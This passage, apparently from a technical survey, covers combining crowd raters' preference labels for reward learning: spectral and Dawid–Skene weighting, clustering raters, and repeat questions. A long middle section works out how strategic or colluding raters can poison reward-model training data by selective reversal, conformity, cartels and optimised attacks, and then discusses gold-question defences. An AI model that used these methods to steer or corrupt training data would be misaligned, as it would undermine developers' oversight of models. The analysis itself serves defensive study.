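This test needs raters who have judged enough of the same comparisons. With 20 shared comparisons, the agreement rate between two raters has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 27 points is usually visible. One or two shared comparisons are too few to show that gap for a single pair, though an analyst can pool the evidence from many pairs. The test also doesn't show why a group agrees. A second large eigenvalue could come from a shared taste, a shared misreading of the instructions, a habit of choosing longer outputs, or collusion. A rater with a sincere taste that nobody else shares will look careless until someone repeats a question to see whether the rater gives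 the same answer.

### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this idea in reward learning with Crowd-PrefRL, which trains simulated robots on a crowd's preferences. The robot tries out movements, and Crowd-PrefRL picks pairs of short clips on which several reward models disagree. The spectral method combines the crowd's answers to each pair into one label, and the reward models learn from these labels. The robot then practises against the learned reward before the next round of questions.

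The simulated raters followed the Boltzmann model with reliabilities between 0.1 and 10, made accidental errors up to 20 percent of the time, and in some cases gave slightly more weight to the end of a clip. Most had error rates between 15 and 40 percent, close to the 12 to 37 percent an earlier study found among people.

Chhan and colleagues first drew 100 random crowds of each size, with 7, 11 or 15 raters, for a task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk. Spectral labels had a lower error rate than majority vote in about 90 percent of crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. They also beat the best single rater in nearly every crowd. The advantage over majority vote grew when some raters were much better than others, as expected of a method that helps mainly by weighting raters unequally.

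They then trained robots on three tasks: two-legged walking, four-legged walking and running. They used two crowds of 15 raters. For one crowd, the spectral labels were about four points more accurate than majority vote, and for the other, the two methods were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, robots trained on spectral labels earned more reward on all three tasks than robots trained on majority-vote labels, and on both walking tasks they earned nearly as much as robots trained on error-free labels. With the second crowd, the differences were small.

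Chhan and colleagues ran each experiment ten times but averaged only six runs, leaving out the two best and the two worst. The averages therefore don't show how often training went badly, and the error bars understate the variation between runs. The larger advantage also comes from a crowd chosen because the spectral method labelled it well.

Chhan and colleagues tested for minority views using a simulated one-legged robot that could run forward or jump. Of 15 simulated raters, 11 judged clips by forward speed and 4 by height. The team trained the robot on the average of the two goals, then collected 100 pairs of its attempts at two points in training.

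After 25,000 training steps, the robot's attempts that did well on one goal tended to do slightly worse on the other, and the two groups' spectral weights separated near zero. After 100,000 steps, its best attempts were good at both goals, so the groups rarely disagreed and their weights no longer separated. An analyst can detect groups only from pairs on which their preferences differ, so the choice of outputs to compare can determine whether a minority is visible.

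The researchers tested a crowd of 150 raters, with 110 in one group and 40 in the other. A clustering method that chose the number of groups from the weights found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. When the researchers ran the spectral method separately within each of the two inferred groups, about 1 percent of the minority's labels were wrong and none of the majority's were. They didn't train robots on these labels or say how a developer should balance the two goals.

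The clear split near zero probably depended on how strongly the goals conflicted. A minority gets negative weights in the leading eigenvector only if it disagrees with the majority on more than half the pairs. With 70 percent agreement, as in the two-camp example, camp B and a group of careless raters would both get smaller positive weights. Clustering those weights would separate either group from the majority, but wouldn't show whether its members were careless or sincerely disagreed. Chhan and colleagues don't report a test on a crowd with both a minority and a group of careless raters.

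### Clustering raters by agreement

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cluster raters directly by how often the raters agree with each other. They compute an agreement score for each pair of raters from the items both have labelled. For tasks with one label per item, this score is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They subtract the score from 1 to get a distance, then use these distances to group raters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Finally, they combine the labels within each cluster and train a classifier to predict every cluster's label.

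One study assembled 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. Fifteen had enough raters for clustering to make sense. One of these contained social-media posts in Nigerian Pidgin, and its 11 raters fell into clusters of three, three and five. The simplest version of the clustering method trains one classifier per cluster and lets the classifiers vote. It scored higher than a classifier trained on majority labels in 11 of the 15 datasets, and higher than a vote among classifiers trained on individual raters in 11.

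Some of the largest gains reflect a failed baseline. On the Pidgin posts, macro-$F_1$ (the $F_1$ score averaged over the labels) rose from 23.5 with the majority baseline to 51.4. But 55 percent of those posts are negative, so labeling every post negative would score about 23.7. The majority baselines for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also scored almost exactly what a classifier would get by always giving the same label. All three baselines had apparently learned to do this, so improving on them is little evidence that separating perspectives helps.

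The clusters don't separate error from disagreement either. Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters in advance, usually to the smallest number of labels on any item. If that number is three, the algorithm returns three groups even when all the raters share one perspective. Careless raters can also end up in the same cluster because they are all far from everyone else. An analyst should check whether the members of a cluster agree with one another, since raters who share a perspective should have high agreement.

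Belay and colleagues also made the final prediction by a vote across clusters. Although the method uses the minority's labels in training, they scored this prediction against the original majority label.

### A separate latent label for each class of raters

A mixture model can infer the groups of raters and their preferences together, so unlike NUTMEG, it doesn't need the analyst to say who belongs to which group. In the model, each rater belongs to one of several groups, and each group has its own latent label for every pair of outputs. A rater's accuracy is the probability of giving their own group's label.

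EM can fit such a model by alternating between the two problems. Given the current guess about who belongs to which class, it infers each class's labels and each rater's accuracy. Given the labels, it updates the membership probabilities with Bayes' rule. For rater $j$ and classes A and B,

$$\frac{P(j\in B\mid \text{answers})}{P(j\in A\mid \text{answers})}=\frac{w_B}{w_A}\prod_i\frac{P(y_{ij}\mid z_i^{B})}{P(y_{ij}\mid z_i^{A})},$$

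where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of raters in each class and $z_i^A$ and $z_i^B$ are the classes' labels for pair $i$.

If both camps give a pair the same label, a rater's answer doesn't change the odds that the rater belongs to one camp or the other. On a contested pair, an answer from a rater with accuracy 0.9 changes those odds by a factor of nine. If camp B has 40 percent of the raters and a new rater with that accuracy sides with it on three contested pairs, the odds that the rater belongs to camp B are $(0.4/0.6)\times 9^3$, or 486 to 1. When 30 percent of pairs are contested, ten comparisons include about three contested pairs, which is enough to place a careful rater if the camps' labels are already known.

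Finding those labels is harder. If three of the ten raters answer each pair, camp B's label rests on a single answer for half of the pairs and on no answer for one pair in six. Giving each class its own reward model would help, because the model can generalize from the answers on one pair to similar pairs.

The number of classes determines how much disagreement counts as error. With one class, the model is Dawid–Skene, and every departure from the shared label counts as an error. With a separate class for every rater, no answer counts as an error, and the model fits perfectly as long as no rater answers the same question twice. A statistical penalty for extra parameters can favour a number in between, but it only balances fit against complexity and doesn't establish what raters meant. Chhan and colleagues point out that several methods for training language models on diverse preferences require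 the developer to fix the number of groups in advance.

The sign of each class's preferences is also ambiguous, so a coordinated group that always chose the output it considered worse would look like a group that sincerely held the opposite preferences.

Some older models cluster raters but still assume that each item has one true label. Belay and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Venanzi and colleagues that groups workers into communities while estimating their reliability and the true labels. Each community has a typical pattern of errors, so such a model can accurately fit how camp B labels items and still count its preferences as mistakes.

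### Asking the same question twice

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Asking each rater the same question twice could show whether their disagreements come from error or from different preferences. If the raters shared the same preferences and erred equally often, each would repeat their earlier choice 72.6 percent of the time, whereas if none of them erred, they would always repeat it.

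Suppose the raters had repeated their own answers 82 percent of the time, which corresponds to a slip rate of 10 percent. If slips were the only source of disagreement, two raters would also agree 82 percent of the time, so their lower agreement rate of 72.6 percent would mean that some of their preferences differ. Dividing the covariance between raters by the covariance between one rater's repeated answers gives $(2\times0.726-1)/(2\times0.82-1)\approx0.71$, so two raters' underlying preferences would match on about 85 percent of pairs. This calculation needs repeated answers but no answer key and no assumption about who is right.

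Even a careful rater may change their mind when shown a close pair a second time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater gives the same answer twice on only 61 percent of pairs with a score gap of 1, compared with 91 percent at a gap of 3. A rater whose repeated pairs happened to be close would look unreliable, so raters should get repeated pairs of similar difficulty. The two outputs should also switch places the second time, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent.

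Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their costing example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats give only a rough measure of a rater's consistency. If a developer accepted every rater who gave the same answer both times on at least 14 of 20 repeated items, about 13 percent of the careless raters in the table above would pass. The test is therefore better suited to adjusting a rater's weight than to dismissing the rater.

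### Do the answers reflect preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should settle whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research in which people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart, and on experiments in which changing the wording altered people's choices. They distinguish between answers with no opinion behind them, preferences that people construct on the spot, failures of the rating task, and stable preferences.

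Ghafouri and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from PRISM, where some people scored an identical exchange with the same model more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 showed no real opinion, 14 showed preferences constructed on the spot, 4 came from confusion or inattention, and 1 reflected a real but unsettled view. In one case, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader had in mind.

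These counts don't show how common such answers are, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences. The classification also depended partly on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as having no opinion behind them, but this result follows closely from how they defined the category.

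The headline inconsistency rate for PRISM, about 20 percent of similar pairs, is weaker evidence of self-contradiction because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses. A rater can reasonably give different scores to different responses.

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency without repeating questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five ratings, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected if the same rater's prompts had been grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the themes explain little about how the rater scores harm. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no clear gap between consistent and inconsistent raters.

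They then split the raters at the median and removed the less consistent half, about 50 of the dataset's 100 raters. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by 13.2 points out of 100. This is the difference between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes it as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

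The 18.6 percent figure for reversed majority verdicts also needs care, because it may combine changes from two comparisons. In the simulation in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the percentage, but the total of 28 would be 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts.

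High variance within a theme may not be a fault. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons a harm score of 90, while another gives 20 to a question about museum pieces and 90 to a request for bomb-making instructions. The second rater's scores vary more because they draw finer distinctions. Filtering by this ratio could remove a camp that judges harm case by case and is more permissive as a result. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological measures explained little of the inconsistency. There is therefore no sign that the filter mainly removed a group defined by those traits, but a camp need not share any of them.

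The opposing view is that disagreement carries information that developers should keep. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's work on offensive texts supports this view, because it shows that ratings depend on who the raters are, which wouldn't happen if the answers were random. The two positions are largely compatible, because one concerns variation within a person's answers and the other concerns differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend preserving differences between raters who are each consistent. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

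There is more disagreement over raters who are partly consistent. Removing them discards some real preferences, but keeping them at full weight trains the model on some answers that merely reflect wording. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency makes a better reward model.

### Consistent raters who answer a different question

A rater can pass every consistency test and still apply a different standard from the one the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can give the same answers week after week, regardless of order or wording. Raters who share an interpretation will also agree with one another, so in the data they will look the same as a group with different preferences.

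If raters have misunderstood the word, the developer can clarify the instructions or ask separate questions about accuracy, completeness and tone, but if they understand it and value different things, clearer instructions won't produce agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgments, and running statistical tests for items that work differently in different groups. The tests can locate these items, but someone still has to find out why the groups differ and decide which reading the project needs.

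### What are the raters for?

Coyne's three roles for raters help answer that question. The table applies them to the contested pairs in the two-camp example, with one row for each kind of evidence.

| Role of the raters | What camp B's answers are | Suitable checks and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Errors, if the designers side with camp A | Designers' gold questions; agreement between raters; removing raters who diverge too much |
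| Evidence about a fact | Errors, if the facts favour camp A | Relevant expertise; agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | Evidence that part of the community disagrees | A representative sample; recording the share on each side |
| Authority | Votes | Representative selection; a fair rule for settling disagreement |

For the last two roles, Coyne advises against judging raters by gold questions or by their agreement with one another. The same objection applies to Dawid–Skene weights, which also depend on agreement. They suit the first two roles better, but even there they may give the wrong camp more weight. If the designers share camp B's preferences, its four raters are 90 percent accurate and camp A's six are 66 percent accurate, although the answers in the dataset haven't changed.

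Projects have differed in whether they screen out raters who disagree. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff for hiring. If they had shared camp A's preferences, a careful rater from camp B would have scored 66 percent and might not have been hired. The Anthropic researchers who collected HH-RLHF let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few who gave very poor answers. The same rater's sincere disagreements could have been useful data there. Coyne classes the first project as extension and the second as evidence.

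Coyne proposes choosing the raters' role according to the question. Whether a medication dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so raters provide evidence about a fact. Whether it is offensive to repeat a swear word from a song depends on a community's standards. A company may reasonably decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and use raters to extend that decision. Coyne treats whether the chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election as a question for public authority. The election had a winner, but the decision to answer or refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

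These assignments are debatable, and a developer might say that accuracy settles the election question too. The authority role also demands more than most projects provide. Coyne holds that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A crowd recruited for its availability meets neither condition, so its majority has no special claim to decide, and nor does its minority.

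One dataset can contain all these kinds of question, so Coyne recommends collecting and processing the answers to each kind separately. Giving each rater a single reliability weight goes against this advice, because a rater who made factual mistakes would also count for less on questions of taste.

Unclear instructions can also divide raters into groups. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's raters had to check whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but were not clearly told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. If raters applied different standards, they would form separate clusters in the agreement matrix even if their tastes were identical. A developer who gave each cluster its own reward model would preserve a difference that a clearer instruction could have removed.

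## How can a rater who knows the estimator gain influence?

An estimator that rewards agreement gives strategic raters several ways to gain weight or to influence the trained model.

### What strategic raters want and need to know

Some raters want to keep their job or earn a bonus. Suppose a developer keeps only raters with an estimated accuracy of at least 75 percent. A careful rater from camp B, the minority in the two-camp example, has an estimated accuracy of 66 percent and would lose the job. The rater could keep it by siding with camp A against their own preference on about 11 of every 100 pairs.

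Other raters want their answers to count for more. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) assumes that each rater tries to maximise the total weight they receive over many rounds. It gives two examples of people exaggerating to gain influence. A user rating a chatbot from 0 to 10 may give only 0s and 10s to pull the average further, and a weather forecaster may overstate the chance of rain so that the forecast has more effect on a combined prediction.

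A rater may also care about the trained model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who misreport their preferences to make the final model behave as they want. Such a rater might accept a lower weight on most comparisons in order to decide the outcome of a few.

The strategies below require different amounts of knowledge. A rater who reverses a few answers only needs to know that weights depend on agreement. A rater who conforms must also guess what the majority will choose, and colluders need a shared rule. The most damaging attacks use the other raters' actual answers, which an attacker might get from a leak or public data.

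### Reversing a few answers

If a rater with accuracy 0.9 reverses 5 percent of their answers, those answers are right only one time in ten, so the rater's estimated accuracy falls to $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$. Their log-odds weight falls by about a sixth, from 2.20 to 1.82. Each reversed answer still adds 1.82 in favor of the output the rater was asked to mark down. Two honest raters with accuracy 0.7 have a combined weight of 1.69, so the strategic rater would outvote them.

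The estimates are unlikely to reveal a drop of 0.04 in a rater's accuracy. With 100 comparisons and an answer key, an accuracy estimate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. It would take about 300 comparisons for the drop to reach two standard errors.

A rater who reverses more answers casts more false votes, but each one gets less weight. The last column multiplies the number of reversed answers by the weight of each.

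| Answers reversed | Estimated accuracy | Weight | Total weight of reversed answers, per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 15 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 21 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 13 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The total is largest when the rater reverses slightly less than a quarter of their answers. A rater who reversed every answer would achieve nothing, because their weight would be −2.20.

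These figures assume that the reversed pairs are typical. A rater can do better by choosing pairs on which the honest raters are split. If the others divide evenly on a pair, either answer agrees with half of them, so a false answer does not lower the rater's estimated accuracy and is more likely to decide the outcome.

If the developer computes weights from earlier batches, a rater with a good record can also start misreporting at the full weight of 2.20 and keep that weight until the next update.

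The damage to a trained model depends on how the developer uses the weights. Suppose the reward model already assigns the better output a 95 percent chance of being preferred, and the developer multiplies each answer's loss by the rater's log-odds weight. One reversed answer with weight 1.82 then pushes the scores as hard as about 41 correct answers from raters with accuracy 0.7. RE-PO discounts answers to which the language model assigns a low probability, so the push from this reversed answer would be 0.19, compared with 0.95 in ordinary DPO. Under RE-PO, a strategic rater would have the most effect on pairs where the language model assigns the false choice a probability of about 29 percent, which gives a push of 0.42.

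### Voting with the majority

Camp B's raters can increase their weight by hiding most of their disagreement with camp A. In the two-camp example, the camps disagree on 30 percent of pairs. Suppose a camp B rater votes with camp A on everything except the 5 percent of pairs that matter most to that rater. The rater's estimated accuracy is again 0.86, so their weight nearly triples, from 0.66 to 1.82.

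But on the other 25 percent of pairs, the rater now votes for outputs they don't want, also at a weight of 1.82. If the rater cares about weighted votes, conforming benefits them only if each key pair matters about eleven times as much as each of the others. If raters may skip comparisons, the rater can skip those other pairs instead. The estimated accuracy is then 0.85 and the weight 1.71, and each key pair only has to matter about three times as much as each of the others.

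Conformity can change outcomes when few raters judge each pair. Suppose three of the ten raters judge a key pair, two from camp B and one from camp A. With weights estimated from honest ratings, the rater from camp A wins 2.20 to 1.33. If both raters from camp B have conformed on other pairs, they win 3.63 to 2.20. When all ten raters judge the pair, camp A's six raters still outweigh camp B's four, 13.2 to 7.3, even if camp B has conformed.

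If all of camp B follows this strategy, the camp also becomes harder to detect. The second eigenvalue of the agreement matrix, which revealed camp B earlier, falls from 1.8 to 0.3. An analyst would see raters who almost always agree, and the reward model would be trained as if camp B shared camp A's taste on the 25 percent of pairs where camp B's raters went along with camp A.

A rater who wants only pay or standing has no reason to vote against the estimated truth on any pair. If camp A determines the estimated truth, a rater from camp B who always votes with camp A gets the full weight of 2.20. The same incentive applies to factual questions. A pharmacist who knows that the other raters share a misconception about a drug can protect their own estimated accuracy by giving the same wrong answer.

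### Copying one another

Raters who copy one another agree whether or not they are accurate. Suppose twenty honest raters have accuracy 0.7, and $m$ other raters give identical answers that are unrelated to which output is better. The $m$ raters don't need to communicate while they work, because they could agree beforehand on a rule, such as choosing the output whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. Always choosing the output on the left would not work, because their answers would never vary and their covariances would be zero.

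With answers coded as +1 and −1, each rater's variance is 1. Two honest raters have a covariance of $(2\times0.7-1)^2=0.16$, two colluders have a covariance of 1, and an honest rater and a colluder have a covariance of 0. The covariance matrix therefore splits into two blocks, whose leading eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_{\text{honest}}=1+19\times0.16=4.04,\qquad \lambda_{\text{colluders}}=m.$$

Five colluders are enough to take all the weight in the leading eigenvector of the whole matrix, leaving the twenty honest raters with zero. Excluding the diagonal, which holds the variances, lowers both groups' eigenvalues by 1, so the colluders' eigenvalue is still larger, at 4 versus 3.04.

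Parisi and colleagues proved that their spectral method tolerates small cartels, and this example is consistent with that. Four colluders have an eigenvalue of 4, just below the honest raters' 4.04, so with unlimited data the leading eigenvector gives the colluders zero weight. The size of cartel the method tolerates depends on the number and accuracy of the honest raters. Against twenty honest raters with accuracy 0.9, whose eigenvalue is 13.2, a cartel would need fourteen members to take over the leading eigenvector. Against a hundred honest raters with accuracy 0.7, it would need seventeen, or about 15 percent of all raters.

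Colluders can avoid giving identical answers, which are easy to notice, by sometimes departing from their shared rule. If each follows it 90 percent of the time, any two of them agree on 82 percent of pairs, the same rate as two careful raters from one camp. Six such colluders have an eigenvalue of 4.2, which is still large enough. An analyst could infer from the second large eigenvalue that there are two groups, but not which one is honest.

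Dawid–Skene has the same weakness. If the one-coin model takes the colluders' shared answer as the true label, it predicts all $m$ copies perfectly and gives the honest raters an accuracy of 1/2. The answers to each pair then have probability $2^{-21}$, or a log-probability of −14.6. If the model takes the real labels as true, the average log-probability is about $-12.8-0.69m$, because each colluder then has an estimated accuracy of about 1/2. With three or more colluders, the false solution fits better, and it gives them an estimated accuracy of 1. But even with five colluders, EM can still settle on the real labels if it starts close to them.

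### Optimised attacks on rating data

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, combined misreporting and conformity in an automated attack on Dawid–Skene. The attacker controls several raters and tries to maximize the number of estimated labels changed plus the sum of those raters' estimated accuracies on the two labels, with a factor that sets how much keeping the accuracies high matters.

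The attack runs EM on all the answers, honest and false, to compute the labels and rater accuracies the developer would get. It then adjusts the false answers in the direction that most improves the attacker's objective, and repeats both steps. As a result, malicious raters agree with the others on items whose labels they can't change, which raises their weight, and use that weight on items whose estimated labels are close to changing.

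Miao and colleagues added simulated malicious raters to three datasets of real answers. Raters had judged whether a smile in a photograph was genuine in the first, whether two product descriptions referred to the same product in the second, and whether a tweet was positive about a company in the third. Each malicious rater judged as many items as the average honest rater, chosen at random. When 27 percent of raters were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the estimated labels in the smile data. Because there were only two possible labels, changing that many left the new labels almost unrelated to the old ones.

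Even two malicious raters, against 64 honest ones, changed more than 10 percent of the smile labels (more than 213) when each gave 250 answers. Their 500 answers were either false or served to disguise them. Raters who always gave the opposite of the estimated label had little effect, as did raters who answered at random. Dawid–Skene assigned very low accuracies to the raters who gave opposite labels and about 0.5 to the random ones, but it estimated the disguised raters to be at least as reliable as most honest ones.

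The tweets were much more resistant, and the attack changed at most about 2 percent of their labels. Each tweet had 20 honest answers, and each smile had about eight. The number of answers can't fully explain the difference, because the product data had only three per item and were also harder to attack than the smiles. Honest raters probably disagreed more about the smiles, so more of those labels were close to changing.

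The measure counts changes from the labels Dawid–Skene produced before the attack, not errors against an answer key, so some changes could have been corrections. In the main experiments, the attacker knew every honest answer. When the attacker knew the answers to only 30 percent of the items, the attack was weaker but still did better than simple reversal. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* designs attacks for cases where the attacker doesn't know how the developer combines the labels. Its malicious raters also choose which items to label.

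Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied ratings on a continuous scale. They attacked two "truth discovery" algorithms, which alternate between estimating item values and rater weights much as EM does. In one of them, CRH, a rater's weight is

$$w_j=\ln\frac{\text{total squared distance of all raters from the estimated values}}{\text{squared distance of rater } j \text{ from the estimated values}}.$$

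Because these weights use a logarithm, they fall slowly as a rater's squared distance from the estimated values grows. If 42 raters are all equally far from those values, each has a weight of 3.7. If one of them doubles their squared distance, that rater's weight falls to 3.1. The other algorithm, GTM, estimates a variance for each rater and gives less weight to raters with a larger variance.

In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. Fang and colleagues chose 60 texts as targets and added four malicious raters, about 10 percent of the crowd. Under CRH, the malicious raters introduced an average squared error of 93.69, so the typical shift was about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale, which is a moderate bias.

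The malicious raters always kept their ratings within the range of the honest ones. When they had little chance of changing a target text's result, they rated it like everyone else. When malicious raters made up 20 percent of the crowd, CRH gave them higher weights than the honest raters, and GTM gave them lower variances. Raters who chose values at random within the same range shifted the results only slightly. Tahmasebian and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, also describe adversaries who answer some tasks reliably to escape detection and give wrong answers on the ones they target.

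Neither Miao's nor Fang's experiments used comparisons of language-model outputs, and both predate the reward-learning methods described earlier. The 2026 tests by Shejole and colleagues and by Hosseini and colleagues did use comparisons, but most of their adversaries reversed answers according to a fixed rule. Dawid–Skene easily defeated a similar strategy in Miao and colleagues' experiments. Good results against such adversaries are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform against raters who adapt to it.

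These attacks might be easier in reward learning because many preference datasets have only one to four answers per comparison, which leaves few honest answers to outweigh. They might also be harder, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs and a strategic rater would have to give misleading answers consistently across them.

### Misreporting preferences to language models

Raters can also gain from misreporting when the developer doesn't estimate reliability. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raters state how strongly they favour each of two answers. One rater gives them 60 and 40 percent, and all the others give 20 and 80 percent. The developer takes the lowest figure anyone gave each answer, 20 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second, and rescales the two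 to add up to one. The first answer then gets one third and the second gets two thirds.

If the lone rater instead reports about 87 and 13 percent (exactly 13/15 and 2/15), the lowest figures become 20 and 13 percent, which rescale to 60 and 40 percent. The combined verdict then matches the lone rater's real opinion exactly, however many others disagree. The rater needs to know the others' figures to work out what to report.

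This rule is extreme because any single rater can pull an answer's figure down. If ten raters' opinions were simply averaged, the lone rater could raise the first answer's share only from 24 to 28 percent, even by claiming complete certainty.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by answering according to false preferences, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two published methods for training on diverse preferences are also not strategyproof: MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help the worst-off rater, and Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' average reward.

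Their example for the second method has two raters. Rater 1 values only the first feature of an output, and rater 2 values only the second. Output $a$ scores ½ on both features, and output $b$ scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, $a$ wins by a total of 1 to ¾. Rater 1 could answer as if they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first. Output $a$ would then appear worthless to rater 1, its total would fall to ½, and $b$ would win. Rater 1 would gain ¼ and rater 2 would lose ½.

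In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the model almost useless to the group, even with plenty of data. The proof assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It uses a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates their preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Ordinary reward learning gives raters a similar opportunity. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that reward learning implicitly uses the Borda count, which can reward misreporting once raters understand the rule. In the earlier poem example, 60 percent of the raters are in camp A, which ranks the outputs blunt, gentle, praise. Camp B ranks them gentle, praise, blunt. Camp A can make the blunt critique win by claiming to prefer praise to the gentle critique.

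| Average win rate | Both camps honest | Camp A misreports | Both camps misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt critique | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle critique | **70%** | 40% | 20% |
| Pure praise | 20% | 50% | **70%** |

Just over a third of camp A's raters would be enough to change the winner. But camp B dislikes the blunt critique most, so it can respond by also claiming to prefer praise to the gentle critique. Praise then wins, although no rater ranks it first and camp A ranks it last. The trained model would flatter every poet because both camps had tried to avoid a worse result.

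### How much of this do real raters do?

Park and colleagues prove that a rater can gain under a stated rule, as do Kleine Buening and colleagues. In experiments by Miao and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, an algorithm produced the malicious answers, even where people gave the honest ones. Hao and Duan generated all their raters' preferences at random. Their examples of exaggeration concern forecasters and users of rating systems, so they make strategic rating plausible but don't measure how common it is among people who compare chatbot answers.

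The damage in these experiments is probably close to the most that one person working through a queue of comparisons could do, because that person sees neither the other raters' answers nor how their own answers affect the estimates. Someone who runs many accounts is a greater concern, because they can make the accounts agree, compute the best answers and use the accounts to learn how other raters might respond.

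Conformity requires much less effort, but ordinary rating data can't show how common it is. In the data of Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, some of the spammers whose answers resembled other raters' may have been imitating them to protect their pay, and some may have shared the common view. To help separate the two, a developer could pay a random half of the raters a flat rate and the other half a bonus for agreement, give both halves the same comparisons, and see whether the bonus makes raters choose the expected majority answer more often.

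## What makes honest rating worthwhile, and what limits manipulation?

An estimator that scores raters only against one another rewards them for agreeing. The simplest remedy is to score some answers against a standard that doesn't come from the raters.

### Gold questions

Gold questions provide such a standard. In EM, the developer fixes the label of each gold pair at its known value instead of estimating it in the E-step. Each rater's answer to that pair then counts as entirely right or entirely wrong in the estimate of their reliability.

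Very few gold questions are needed to resolve the sign ambiguity. Suppose the estimated labels are either 95 percent right or, if the estimator has reversed them, 95 percent wrong. A match between the gold and estimated labels on one pair favours the first possibility by 19 to 1, and matches on two pairs favour it by 361 to 1.

Measuring each rater's accuracy costs much more. Estimating an accuracy of 0.8 to within five percentage points takes about 250 answers to gold questions per rater. If 5 percent of the questions are gold, a rater must judge 5,000 comparisons before the estimate is that precise. At 50 cents an answer, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' costing example, the gold answers of 40 raters would cost $5,000 and add no new labels. The organiser also has to pay experts for the 250 correct answers.

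Adding gold questions to the data doesn't always defeat colluders. In the earlier example, five raters who followed an arbitrary shared rule could outweigh twenty honest raters with accuracy 0.7. If the developer only adds gold pairs and refits the model, the colluders' labels still have the higher likelihood until about a quarter of all pairs are gold. Starting EM from each rater's accuracy on the gold pairs, or inspecting that accuracy directly, works better because the colluders get about half of those pairs wrong. But the colluders all give the same answers, so they pass or fail a check on gold accuracy together. With 20 gold pairs, there is a 6 percent chance that all five get at least 14 right.

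Gold questions stop working if raters recognise them. A rater who answers the gold pairs with 95 percent accuracy and clicks at random on the rest would get a log-odds weight of 2.94 for worthless answers. Raters may recognise a gold pair because it appears repeatedly, because other raters have shared it, or because it is unusually easy. Easy pairs are also a poor guide to a rater's accuracy on close ones. A developer can look for raters who do much better on gold pairs than their agreement with others on ordinary pairs would suggest.

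A gold question whose answer raters dispute measures whether they share the organiser's taste. In the two-camp example, camp B's careful raters would score only 66 percent on randomly chosen gold pairs if the organiser shared camp A's preferences. If the organiser used only pairs on which the camps agree, both camps would score 90 percent and get equal weights. The gold questions would then measure care instead of taste, but pairs that everyone agrees on also tend to be easy to recognise.

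### Weights based on later outcomes

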